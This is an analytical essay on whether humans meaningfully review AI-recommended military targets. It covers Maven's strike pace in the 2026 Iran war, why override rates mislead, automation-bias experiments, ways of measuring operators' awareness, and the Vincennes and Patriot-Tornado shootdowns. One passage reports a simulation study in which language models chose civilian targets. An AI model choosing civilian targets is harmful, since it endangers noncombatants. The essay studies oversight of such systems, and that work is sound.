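The public figures for the United States are about the pace of strikes. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, marks possible targets and suggests which unit should strike them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

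Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the US and Israeli militaries together hit more targets per day in the opening days of the campaign than militaries had in any other campaign in recent decades. Israel hit about half as many per day in the first days of its bombardment of Gaza.

Other figures concern the labour the software saves. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims a larger saving. Rudaw quotes him as saying that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. With 40-hour weeks, that would be a drop from 50–100 hours of work per target to about five minutes. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's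 figures cover the preparation of targets, of which the final review is only a part.

None of these numbers gives the time a reviewer spent on a target, because none includes the number of reviewers. Suppose 1,000 targets arrive in a day and 20 people review them for 12 hours each:

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target

With only two reviewers, the same pace leaves 1.4 minutes per target. If the 20 reviewers work in pairs and both members examine each of their files, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes.

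The average also doesn't show how reviewers divided their time. Twenty reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 900 isolated radar sites and still have more than two hours for each of the 100 targets near homes. They could also rush through all 1,000 targets and leave the remaining time unused.

*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* treats the ratio of targets to review time as a possible structural limit on human control. The ratio is most useful when it is extreme, because at four seconds per target nobody can have read most of the files. Fourteen minutes per target is enough time for a basic review but doesn't show that one took place.

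Staffing figures would therefore help an outsider more than more figures on pace. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March post in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He added that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but he did not say how much of that time a person has to decide.

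### How a careful and a careless reviewer get the same score

If software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a careful reviewer who studies each one might reject 70 of the wrong targets and 36 right ones that looked doubtful. A careless reviewer who rejects the same number, 106, at random would catch about 11 wrong ones on average.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
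| Wrong targets rejected | 70 | 11 |
| Right targets rejected | 36 | 95 |
| Override rate | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong targets approved | 30 | 89 |

The careless reviewer approves about three times as many wrong targets, yet the override rates are identical. The formula explains why:

override rate = (error rate × share of wrong targets caught) + (share of right targets × share of those rejected)

For the careful reviewer, the override rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.106. An auditor who knows only this rate can't work out the software's error rate or the reviewer's two rejection rates, because many combinations of the three give the same override rate.

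An override rate is easier to interpret when the software's error rate is also known, particularly if the override rate is low. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases and people reject only 1% of its recommendations. Out of every 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and 10 are rejected, so people accept at least 90 wrong targets even if every rejection is correct. This is one of the few firm conclusions an outsider could draw without seeing any files. A high override rate supports no similar conclusion, since reviewers can reject many recommendations for bad reasons. A high rate can also mean that the software is poor, as with the many drug-safety warnings that doctors dismiss because they are irrelevant.

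Telling the two reviewers in the table apart requires an independent check of a sample of their decisions. In a random sample of 100 approved targets, the checkers should find about 3 wrong ones for the careful reviewer and 10 for the careless one, a difference small enough that chance could hide it. Refused targets show the difference more clearly. In a random sample of 20, about 13 would be wrong targets if the reviewer was careful and 2 if the reviewer was careless. An armed force that deletes its files on refused targets would therefore lose the evidence that could show, with the fewest checks, that its reviewers were doing their job.

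To make an override rate interpretable, an armed force would need to release or show an inspector:

- the software's error rate, measured at the threshold in use and repeated when the threshold changes
- a random sample of approved and refused targets, rechecked by people who don't know what the software recommended or what the reviewer decided
- the number of reviewers, their hours and the number of targets each one handled
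- the reason for each refusal, and any changes made to strikes that went ahead

The error rate is hard to measure in war because checkers may never learn who was in a building. Testing before use is easier. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three general-purpose language models through 90 simulated crises and found that all of them chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Those models are now old, and they were tested in simulation, not as part of a targeting system in the field. Average civilian harm from the models' strikes also rose between the early and late turns of a crisis, which suggests that an error rate measured in calm conditions may understate the rate later in a crisis.

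### What experiments have found

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure the error rate. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, and compared the results with an earlier survey of 702 young people with some university education in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds, depending on the round, to judge an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

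In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Because only about half of the advice was wrong, the chance of following wrong advice was about twice as high. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also responded more to evidence of the adviser's quality, switching in 8.5% of cases when told that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Civilians barely distinguished between the two.

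The gap between the cadets and the civilians is encouraging for military training, but the cadets were students taking an online survey for a little course credit, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues cannot say whether training caused the gap.

The same experiment also gives a much larger figure for rejected advice. Cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which the paper treats as distrust of algorithms. Both figures are probably inflated because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as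 having rejected the advice. An armed force that defined overrides this way would also count such agreement as an override.

People in another experiment followed bad advice far more often, even with no time limit on their decisions. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which it had contained, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs.

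The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision on whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% before the robot spoke to 53.8%, close to chance. The participants were ordinary volunteers, and the task was not modelled on real military targeting. Extra time gave them no new evidence, because the marked images were no longer visible. An officer can likewise spend ten minutes looking at a screen that shows only a recommendation and a confidence score without gaining any new evidence.

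An override log from this experiment would look reassuring, even though the robot's advice was random and following it made people's decisions worse. The robot disagreed with people half the time, and they overrode it in 41.7% of those cases. They almost never overrode it when it agreed. Their overall override rate was therefore about 21%, twice that of the careful reviewer in the invented example.

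Shorter times can still harm performance. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the effect its title describes, and reviews earlier studies in which people without a deadline took an average of 5 to 6 seconds to compare two faces. Accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% when they appeared for 2 seconds or more. These results suggest that a task has a minimum time below which performance falls steeply. But face matching is a narrow task in which all the evidence is on the screen.

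Above that minimum, taking longer does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people took 28.9 seconds on average with an interface that started from the AI's recommendation and 48.5 seconds with one built around hypotheses, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. However, people who started from a recommendation became more inclined than a control group to give a positive answer, and this tendency grew as the experiment went on. If the question were whether a building is a military target, that shift would mean more attacks, and measuring decision time and overall accuracy would not reveal it.

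Explaining an AI's predictions does not reliably improve people's decisions. Participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy did not improve. The most strongly persuasive explanations also made people much slower, so an inspector would have been wrong to take the longer decision times as a sign of care.

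*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. People used automatic cues about as much when tired as when alert, but became more confident in their false alarms. An override rate could therefore also stay steady through a night shift while reviewers' judgement got worse.

Experiments are moving closer to real targeting software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of a military decision-support system. According to its findings, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), trust varied with people's predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information on the interface. An acceptance rate measured with one interface or type of mission may therefore not apply to another.

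### The case for a minimum time

Some campaigners want a legal minimum decision time. Jacqueline Viteznik, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. The number comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of the road, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. At the upper end, research on combat identification found that delays of about ten seconds in position updates significantly reduced effectiveness.

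Viteznik would exempt defences against incoming rockets and shells, where the projectile's flight time limits how long people have to decide, and would let commanders waive the rule when necessary. The main objection is that an enemy without such a rule would fire first. She replies that US forces already work with delays, and that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

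A floor has a practical advantage over words such as "enough" and "adequate" because a computer can enforce it and an inspector can check the timestamps. It would catch approvals that no human could have considered. But five seconds is very little for a decision about a building. Viteznik's own example is a Patriot operator who had less than ten seconds to override the system before it hit a friendly Tornado jet in 2003, which she accepts was too short. The reported 20-second checks in Gaza would have passed. Her proposed clock also stops at the engagement, so an officer could approve after one second and let the other four run out. To protect any thinking time, the clock would need to stop at the approval.

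Defenders of fast approvals argue that the thinking may have happened earlier. This is a serious argument about the first day in Iran, when US forces worked from a target list that Central Command had kept for a long time, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. A thousand strikes in 24 hours may have followed months of study, and an officer approving one might reasonably have needed only to confirm that nothing had changed. The argument is weaker for targets found during the campaign. Klare writes that Maven can use damage reports to produce new target lists within minutes, which leaves little earlier study to rely on.

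Earlier work on a target can also go out of date. A preliminary US assessment of the strike on a school in Minab suggests that the maps still failed to show that part of a former military base had become a school. The decision time for a planned strike should therefore be read alongside the date someone last checked the evidence. A ten-second approval can be sound if an analyst looked at the site that morning and found it unchanged, and the targeting file should contain that analyst's name and the time of the check.

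## Can investigators establish what an operator knew when firing?

Even a targeting file with the analyst's name and the time of the last check doesn't show whether the approving officer read it. Human-performance specialists can measure what operators know during a task, but mostly in simulators, where an experimenter can stop the action and already knows the right answers. In a war, nobody can stop the action or know the answers in advance, so investigators have to work from the traces an operator leaves.

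### Three levels of awareness

The most widely used account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. She divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft that has just left a nearby airport and is flying towards the ship:

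| Level | Question for the operator | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is the aircraft climbing or descending? | Climbing | Descending |
| Comprehension | What is it, most likely? | An airliner on its normal route | A fighter starting an attack |
| Projection | What will it do in the next two minutes? | Pass overhead, still climbing | Come close enough to fire |

An operator who gets the first answer wrong may reason sensibly from it and still cause a disaster. The levels can also fail separately. For example, an operator who has been expecting an attack all morning may read an airliner's altitude correctly but still mistake the plane for a fighter.

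Experienced officers do misremember what an aircraft was doing. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes simulator tests in which US Navy teams remembered descending aircraft as ascending and the reverse, and confused track 7003 with track 7033. The Navy had started the research after the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, wrongly believing that it was descending towards them.

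Some researchers doubt that situational awareness is a single thing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) quotes two critics who call it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others attribute it to a whole team and its equipment, which fits a kill chain where one person watches the sensors and another decides to fire. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker warns that investigators use the term to blame people after an accident. Reporting that a crew "lost situational awareness" mostly repeats that they were wrong, without explaining what they saw or why they misread it.

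### Stopping a simulation to ask questions

Moens and colleagues combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. The one with the most evidence behind it is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which works as follows:

1. Operators complete three to five practice runs and then begin a realistic scenario.
2. At a random moment, at least three minutes in, the experimenter freezes the scenario and hides the displays.
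3. Operators have up to two minutes to answer 10 to 15 questions about all three levels.
4. The scenario resumes, and the experimenter freezes it once or twice more at intervals of three to six minutes.
5. Experts who know the full situation supply the right answers, and the experimenter scores each level separately.

The random timing stops operators from preparing, and the hidden displays stop them from looking up the answers.

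Researchers judge this kind of measure partly by its sensitivity, meaning how often it detects a difference in awareness that they had reason to expect, such as between a clear display and a cluttered one. Endsley found that SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. These are percentages of studies comparing conditions, so they don't mean SAGAT would identify 94% of operators who misunderstood a situation.

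The main evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by its inventor, although these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Each study needs its own questions, and those in published studies may be better than the ones an armed force would write. There is little evidence on whether the questions give consistent results. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items in a test agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

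The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while the scenario keeps running and the displays stay on. The operator accepts each question when ready, and the experimenter records the answer and how long it took. SPAM's sensitivity was only 64%. Operators can put a question off until they are less busy, so the method tends to miss the moments when awareness is most at risk. Its questions harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT.

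Self-rating takes much less effort. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate how well they understood the situation once the task is over. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload rather than awareness, and people who succeed may rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. In one study that measured accuracy and confidence separately, higher SART scores went with more confidence and less accuracy.

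An officer who tells an investigator "I understood the target" is rating her own understanding after learning how the attack ended. Her statement can explain what she was looking for or why she was in a hurry, but it is weak evidence of how much she knew when she fired, especially if the strike went well.

Trained observers can rate operators' awareness instead. Their ratings agreed with SAGAT scores in a study of 14 infantry participants, but that sample is too small to establish much. In several tools for rating medical teams, observers agreed with each other less about awareness than about other skills, probably because they can't see awareness directly.

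### What eye movements reveal

Eye trackers are cameras that record where a person is looking. They cover only the first level, perception. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT, only four found a significant correlation between SAGAT scores and at least one eye measure.

A frigate simulation shows that people can look at something without noticing it. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students had to classify aircraft by threat, shoot down hostile ones and react when a harmless or uncertain aircraft turned hostile, which happened 128 times in 64 minutes. About half also had a table beside the radar that listed every change. The others missed 13.2% of the critical changes.

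These students looked at the changed aircraft in 89.1% of cases and missed 13.2% of the changes. Even if they missed all of the 10.9% they didn't look at, they also missed 2.3% that they did look at. In at least one miss in six, then, the student looked at the aircraft but didn't react. Some of these students may have noticed the change but been too busy to respond, because the researchers counted a change as missed if the student took no action within 15 seconds.

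Students had at least a 17% chance of looking at a changed aircraft even when they missed the change. By the Bayes ratio used earlier for the warehouse log, a look therefore multiplies the odds that a student noticed the change by no more than about six, even if students always looked at the changes they noticed. The length of the look provides some further evidence. Students without the table spent an average of 1.7 seconds on changed aircraft that they noticed and 0.7 seconds on those that they looked at but missed.

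A record that the operator never looked is more damaging. In an earlier radar simulation, people were more likely to miss changes they hadn't looked at (Vachon, Vallières and colleagues, 2012, *Nonexplicit Change Detection in Complex Dynamic Settings*). Their pupils also widened at changes they looked at but missed, which suggests their eyes registered something they weren't aware of.

Eye tracking is harder with real officers and real equipment. *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, 1997) describes a study that put head-mounted trackers on seven US Navy officers in a simulated cruiser control room. Electrical interference from equipment complicated the data, and the officers differed widely in how they scanned their screens. They looked at a new decision-support display about 5.5 times a minute and spent less than a third of their time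 on it. In the 1996 tests of a similar display, observers who checked once a minute recorded officers as attending to it 66% of the time. The two studies used different officers, but an observer may easily count someone who glances at a screen every ten seconds as watching it, and an inspector standing behind an operator could make the same mistake.

### A quiz for a command post

Commanders and staff can also take a SAGAT test, if the exercise is large enough to give them a situation to keep track of. Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016), in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, studied a two-week exercise involving a US division headquarters, a US brigade and a British one. Twice a day, the exercise stopped and about eight questions appeared on each person's screen, such as how long ago the last medical evacuation took place, or what the enemy would attack within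 the next two hours. Subject-matter experts took the correct answers from the simulation.

The researchers then compared the scores of 89 staff with their emails. They found no connection in the first week, but in the second, people with lower scores tended to email more colleagues. Writing emails may have distracted them, or people who were already confused may have been asking for help. Buchler and colleagues couldn't tell which, because their data included each message's sender, receiver and time but not its text. An investigator with a similar log from a real strike would face the same problem.

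Everyone in a unit also answered the same questions, regardless of job. A supply officer could score badly despite knowing everything the job required. An awareness score is only as relevant as its questions, which for someone approving strikes should concern the target, the people near it and the age of the evidence.

### What can replace the freeze in combat

An armed force can't use SAGAT in combat because the method requires pausing the action to question operators, and combat can't be paused. Hiding an air-defence crew's screens for two minutes would leave them unable to defend themselves. Nobody would know the correct answers either, so the crew's responses couldn't be scored. The questions can also change what an operator knows, because someone asked "Is the aircraft climbing?" will probably check.

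The best substitute is a recording of everything on the operator's screen, along with the operator's clicks and commands. It is particularly valuable for remote weapons. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a remote operator's sensory connection with the machine runs through the interface. The recording therefore contains nearly everything the operator could see of the target.

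A screen recording leaves out what people told the operator. In the command-post exercise, the wider staff of 213 exchanged more than 19,000 emails, and the logs held 3,191 phone calls. An investigator would need the messages and the audio as well as the screen recording.

To let investigators judge the quality of the information on the screen, the system has to store when a sensor collected each item, as well as a video of the screen. An item may have been collected long before the software loaded it. The nine-hour-old drone footage of the warehouse could carry the label "updated 09:00" because someone copied the file to a new server that morning. The Navy's prototype avoided one version of this problem by displaying an alert's age instead of the clock time when it occurred, because its designers found that officers wanted to know the age.

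The capture should also include where each item came from, because two reports are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate origins. If two independent sources each wrongly mark 10% of civilian buildings as military, both will wrongly mark about 1% of those buildings. If both reports instead repeat the same intercepted phone call, the error rate stays at 10%, although the officer sees two confirmations on the screen.

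Software can calculate how uncertain an assessment is without showing that to the operator. A program that calculates a 62% probability that a building is an ammunition store may display the building to the officer as a solid red icon. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* argues that military decision-support systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty, and proposes a method for testing how much showing it would improve decisions. For an investigator, it matters whether the 62% was on the screen, behind a menu or not available at all, because an officer can't have weighed a number she had no access to.

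Warnings leave clearer evidence because the system can log when each one arrived, when the operator opened and closed it, and what the operator did next. Most people need about 15 seconds to read 60 words, so an operator who closed a 60-word warning after one second didn't read it properly. Leaving a warning open for longer, like taking a long time to decide, proves little about what the operator knew.

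### Whether the information was there, and whether it got through

These records are much better evidence of what information an operator had than of what the operator took in. Investigators need to assess the two separately because they point to different failures. Sharkey describes a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. If the camera showed only the man, the operator could not have seen the wolf, however closely they watched the picture. But the operator may have been able to zoom out, and a careful one would have noticed how little the picture showed. The first warehouse officer, for example, had the same poor footage as anyone else and asked for more.

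Investigators can test whether the information was sufficient by replaying the capture to other trained officers. An investigator could show it to 20 of them under the original time limit, mixed with captures from other strikes and without revealing how any strike ended, then ask them SAGAT-style questions. If only three realise that the footage is nine hours old, the display effectively hid its age. If 18 realise it, the information was available and the operator should probably have noticed it. That wouldn't prove that she did, because two of the 20 missed it.

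Operators may also be unable to find or use information in practice even when it is on the screen. The Navy prototype mostly rearranged data already in the ship's systems. It added an arrow for rising or falling altitude, and the refined version lists the evidence for and against each threat assessment along with the assumptions behind it. Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams, each playing two scenarios with it and two without. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and talked less to clarify the situation. Eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers couldn't tell which parts of the display helped.

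Giving operators more information can make them perform worse. The students in the frigate simulation who had a complete table of changes missed 14.9% of them, no better than those without it, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. They spent only 2.4% of their time looking at the table. People can also miss changes on a sparse screen. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) used a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of trials, participants failed to pick out the changed object at the first attempt.

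The strongest evidence that an operator noticed something is an action that would make little sense if she hadn't. An officer who asks for new footage has almost certainly noticed that the old footage is inadequate, and a crew member who says "it's climbing" over the radio has read the altitude. An operator who silently approves leaves no such evidence, even if she understood the situation.

An armed force could collect the missing evidence by adapting SPAM. Before approving a planned strike, the officer would have to type in the age of the latest footage and the number of people visible near the target, and the system would store these answers with the display capture. Letting people look up answers weakens SPAM as an experimental test of what they already know, but it is useful before a strike because it gets the officer to check the display. A crew with eight seconds to stop a missile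 would not have time for this extra work. Officers would also start answering automatically unless somebody regularly compared their answers with the captures.

### What a certificate from an exercise could promise

A government might prefer to test operators before deployment and certify that they maintain adequate awareness. The certificate would be useful only if awareness in an exercise predicts awareness in battle. Testing that directly would require measuring the same operators in both, and SAGAT cannot be used in battle. Indirect evidence suggests that exercise scores predict awareness poorly when conditions change.

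Workload is one such condition. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people viewing a military digital map detected a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when it happened at the same time as two others. They detected all three simultaneous changes only 37% of the time. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that, of the seven factors it examined, task type had the strongest association with awareness. A certificate earned on air defence would therefore be weak evidence of an operator's awareness when approving strikes on buildings.

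Real conditions don't always worsen performance. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, drivers reacted faster on real roads than in a simulator. The fear of dying may help some operators perform better and overwhelm others, and an exercise can't show which effect it will have on a particular officer.

Even awareness measured during a task only loosely predicts performance on that task. Bakdash, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26. If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, an operator with above-average awareness has about a 58% chance of performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation varied greatly between settings, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. The 2026 meta-analysis describes the association more favourably,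 as moderate.

Certifying a named individual would also take many scenarios, because a single exercise produces few answers. Three freezes with 12 questions each give 36 answers, or 12 for each level of awareness. An operator who gets 10 of the 12 perception questions right scores 83%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

The results are more useful for certifying an arrangement of people, display and workload. They can show that trained operators using a particular version of the software can tell how old the footage is, and that their answers get worse once they have more than, say, ten aircraft to watch. An armed force could then write that limit into its orders. After an attack, an investigator could count the aircraft in the display capture to check whether the crew was within that limit. If there were 30, the investigator could learn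 almost nothing from the certificate about what the crew knew. If there were eight, the certificate would show that a trained crew could have understood the situation, but the investigator would still need the capture, the audio and the crew's actions to find out whether this one did.

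## What do recordings reveal after air defences hit the wrong aircraft?

Air-defence computers already store much of the evidence that investigators would want after an attack, including the tracks of aircraft and often the commands that operators enter. When a crew hits a friendly or civilian aircraft, an official inquiry usually follows, and by then investigators know what the aircraft was. They can therefore compare what the system displayed with what the crew believed.

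### The Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

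Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Aegis combat system on the ship that shot down the airliner had stored data from its radar, command and weapons computers on magnetic tape. Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Virginia recovered almost all the data. They could reconstruct which buttons operators had pressed at their command consoles and what information their readouts had shown.

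The tapes recorded an ordinary civilian flight. The Airbus climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its assigned airway and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. Several crew members remembered something quite different:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
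| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The same operator supplied the recollections at 25 and 10 miles. He remembered the plane descending 4,200 feet when it had actually climbed about 4,500, and he said he couldn't get the figure of 7,800 out of his mind. The figure may have been real, since another crew member also remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that he had seen the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the plane fell into the sea.

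The Vincennes reported that day that the plane was at 7,800 feet and descending, at a speed of 445 knots (about 510 miles an hour). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told the public that it had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes showed that it was flying at 385 knots (about 440 miles an hour) when the ship fired. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the memories of the Vincennes crew against those of sailors on another ship.

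The tapes also helped explain why the crew thought the airliner was an F-14. An operator reported a military identification code, but the ship's main system never registered one for the Airbus. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and the weather that day could have carried its signal unusually far. Nobody identified the aircraft that replied, so this explanation remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

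How long Rogers had to decide depends on the starting point. The crew had 7 minutes 5 seconds between detecting the plane and the decision to fire, and Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. According to Crowe's review, the first report of falling altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

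### What the tapes could not settle

The system could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers had done at their own consoles. One of the advisers, the officer coordinating air defence, passed on reports that the plane was descending. Crist concluded that a glance at the readout in front of this officer would have shown it climbing. The evidence that the officer didn't check is his own testimony that he had relied on people he trusted. The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude.

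Nor could investigators establish why an operator reported a descent while his readout showed a climb. There are at least three explanations:

- Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".
- Fogarty thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the plane approached.
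- Kristen Dotterway, a Navy officer who later reconstructed the events, argued that the crew had looked up the wrong aircraft.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes Dotterway's theory that a reused track number caused a mix-up. The airliner's first track number was 4474, which the system replaced with 4131, the number another US ship was using for it. The system then gave 4474 to an American plane landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that plane's data. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but Dotterway's theory concerns 4474. Fogarty's timeline includes an operator who called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away. However, that operator is not among those who reported a descent, and the senior officers' consoles, where the same mistake would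 have mattered most, left no usable record.

The tapes also can't show whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report that it was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because Rogers had other reasons to fire, some of them true. The plane had left an airfield that fighters used, was heading for his ship and had not answered repeated warnings. An officer had called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

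The best available comparison is the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the plane harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was giving off no military radar signals. This suggests the available information could support the right conclusion. But he was not fighting a gun battle while the plane flew straight towards him, and he gave his account after learning what it was.

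Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no punishment. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist sent the air-defence coordinator a letter of censure, which the defence secretary withdrew on Crowe's advice. Neither side had all the evidence. Fogarty had asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage but had no access to them, and the US Navy kept the tapes from the ship that had fired.

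### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, with a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the Army built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier skies, where misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles are too fast for step-by-step human control.

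Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

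The British board of inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army shared information from its own investigations, but the published British summary mentions no recordings from the Patriot. The board's findings on the aircraft are therefore more precise than its findings on the Patriot crew's decision. The Tornado was at 17,938 feet, beginning its descent and following the published return procedures. Its navigator had checked the switches for identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

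The board also found several faults on the ground:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world and was far too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace.
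- The crew's training covered generic threats but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was the safest thing to do in that minute, but the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. More time to veto the shot would have helped only if the crew had a reason to use it.

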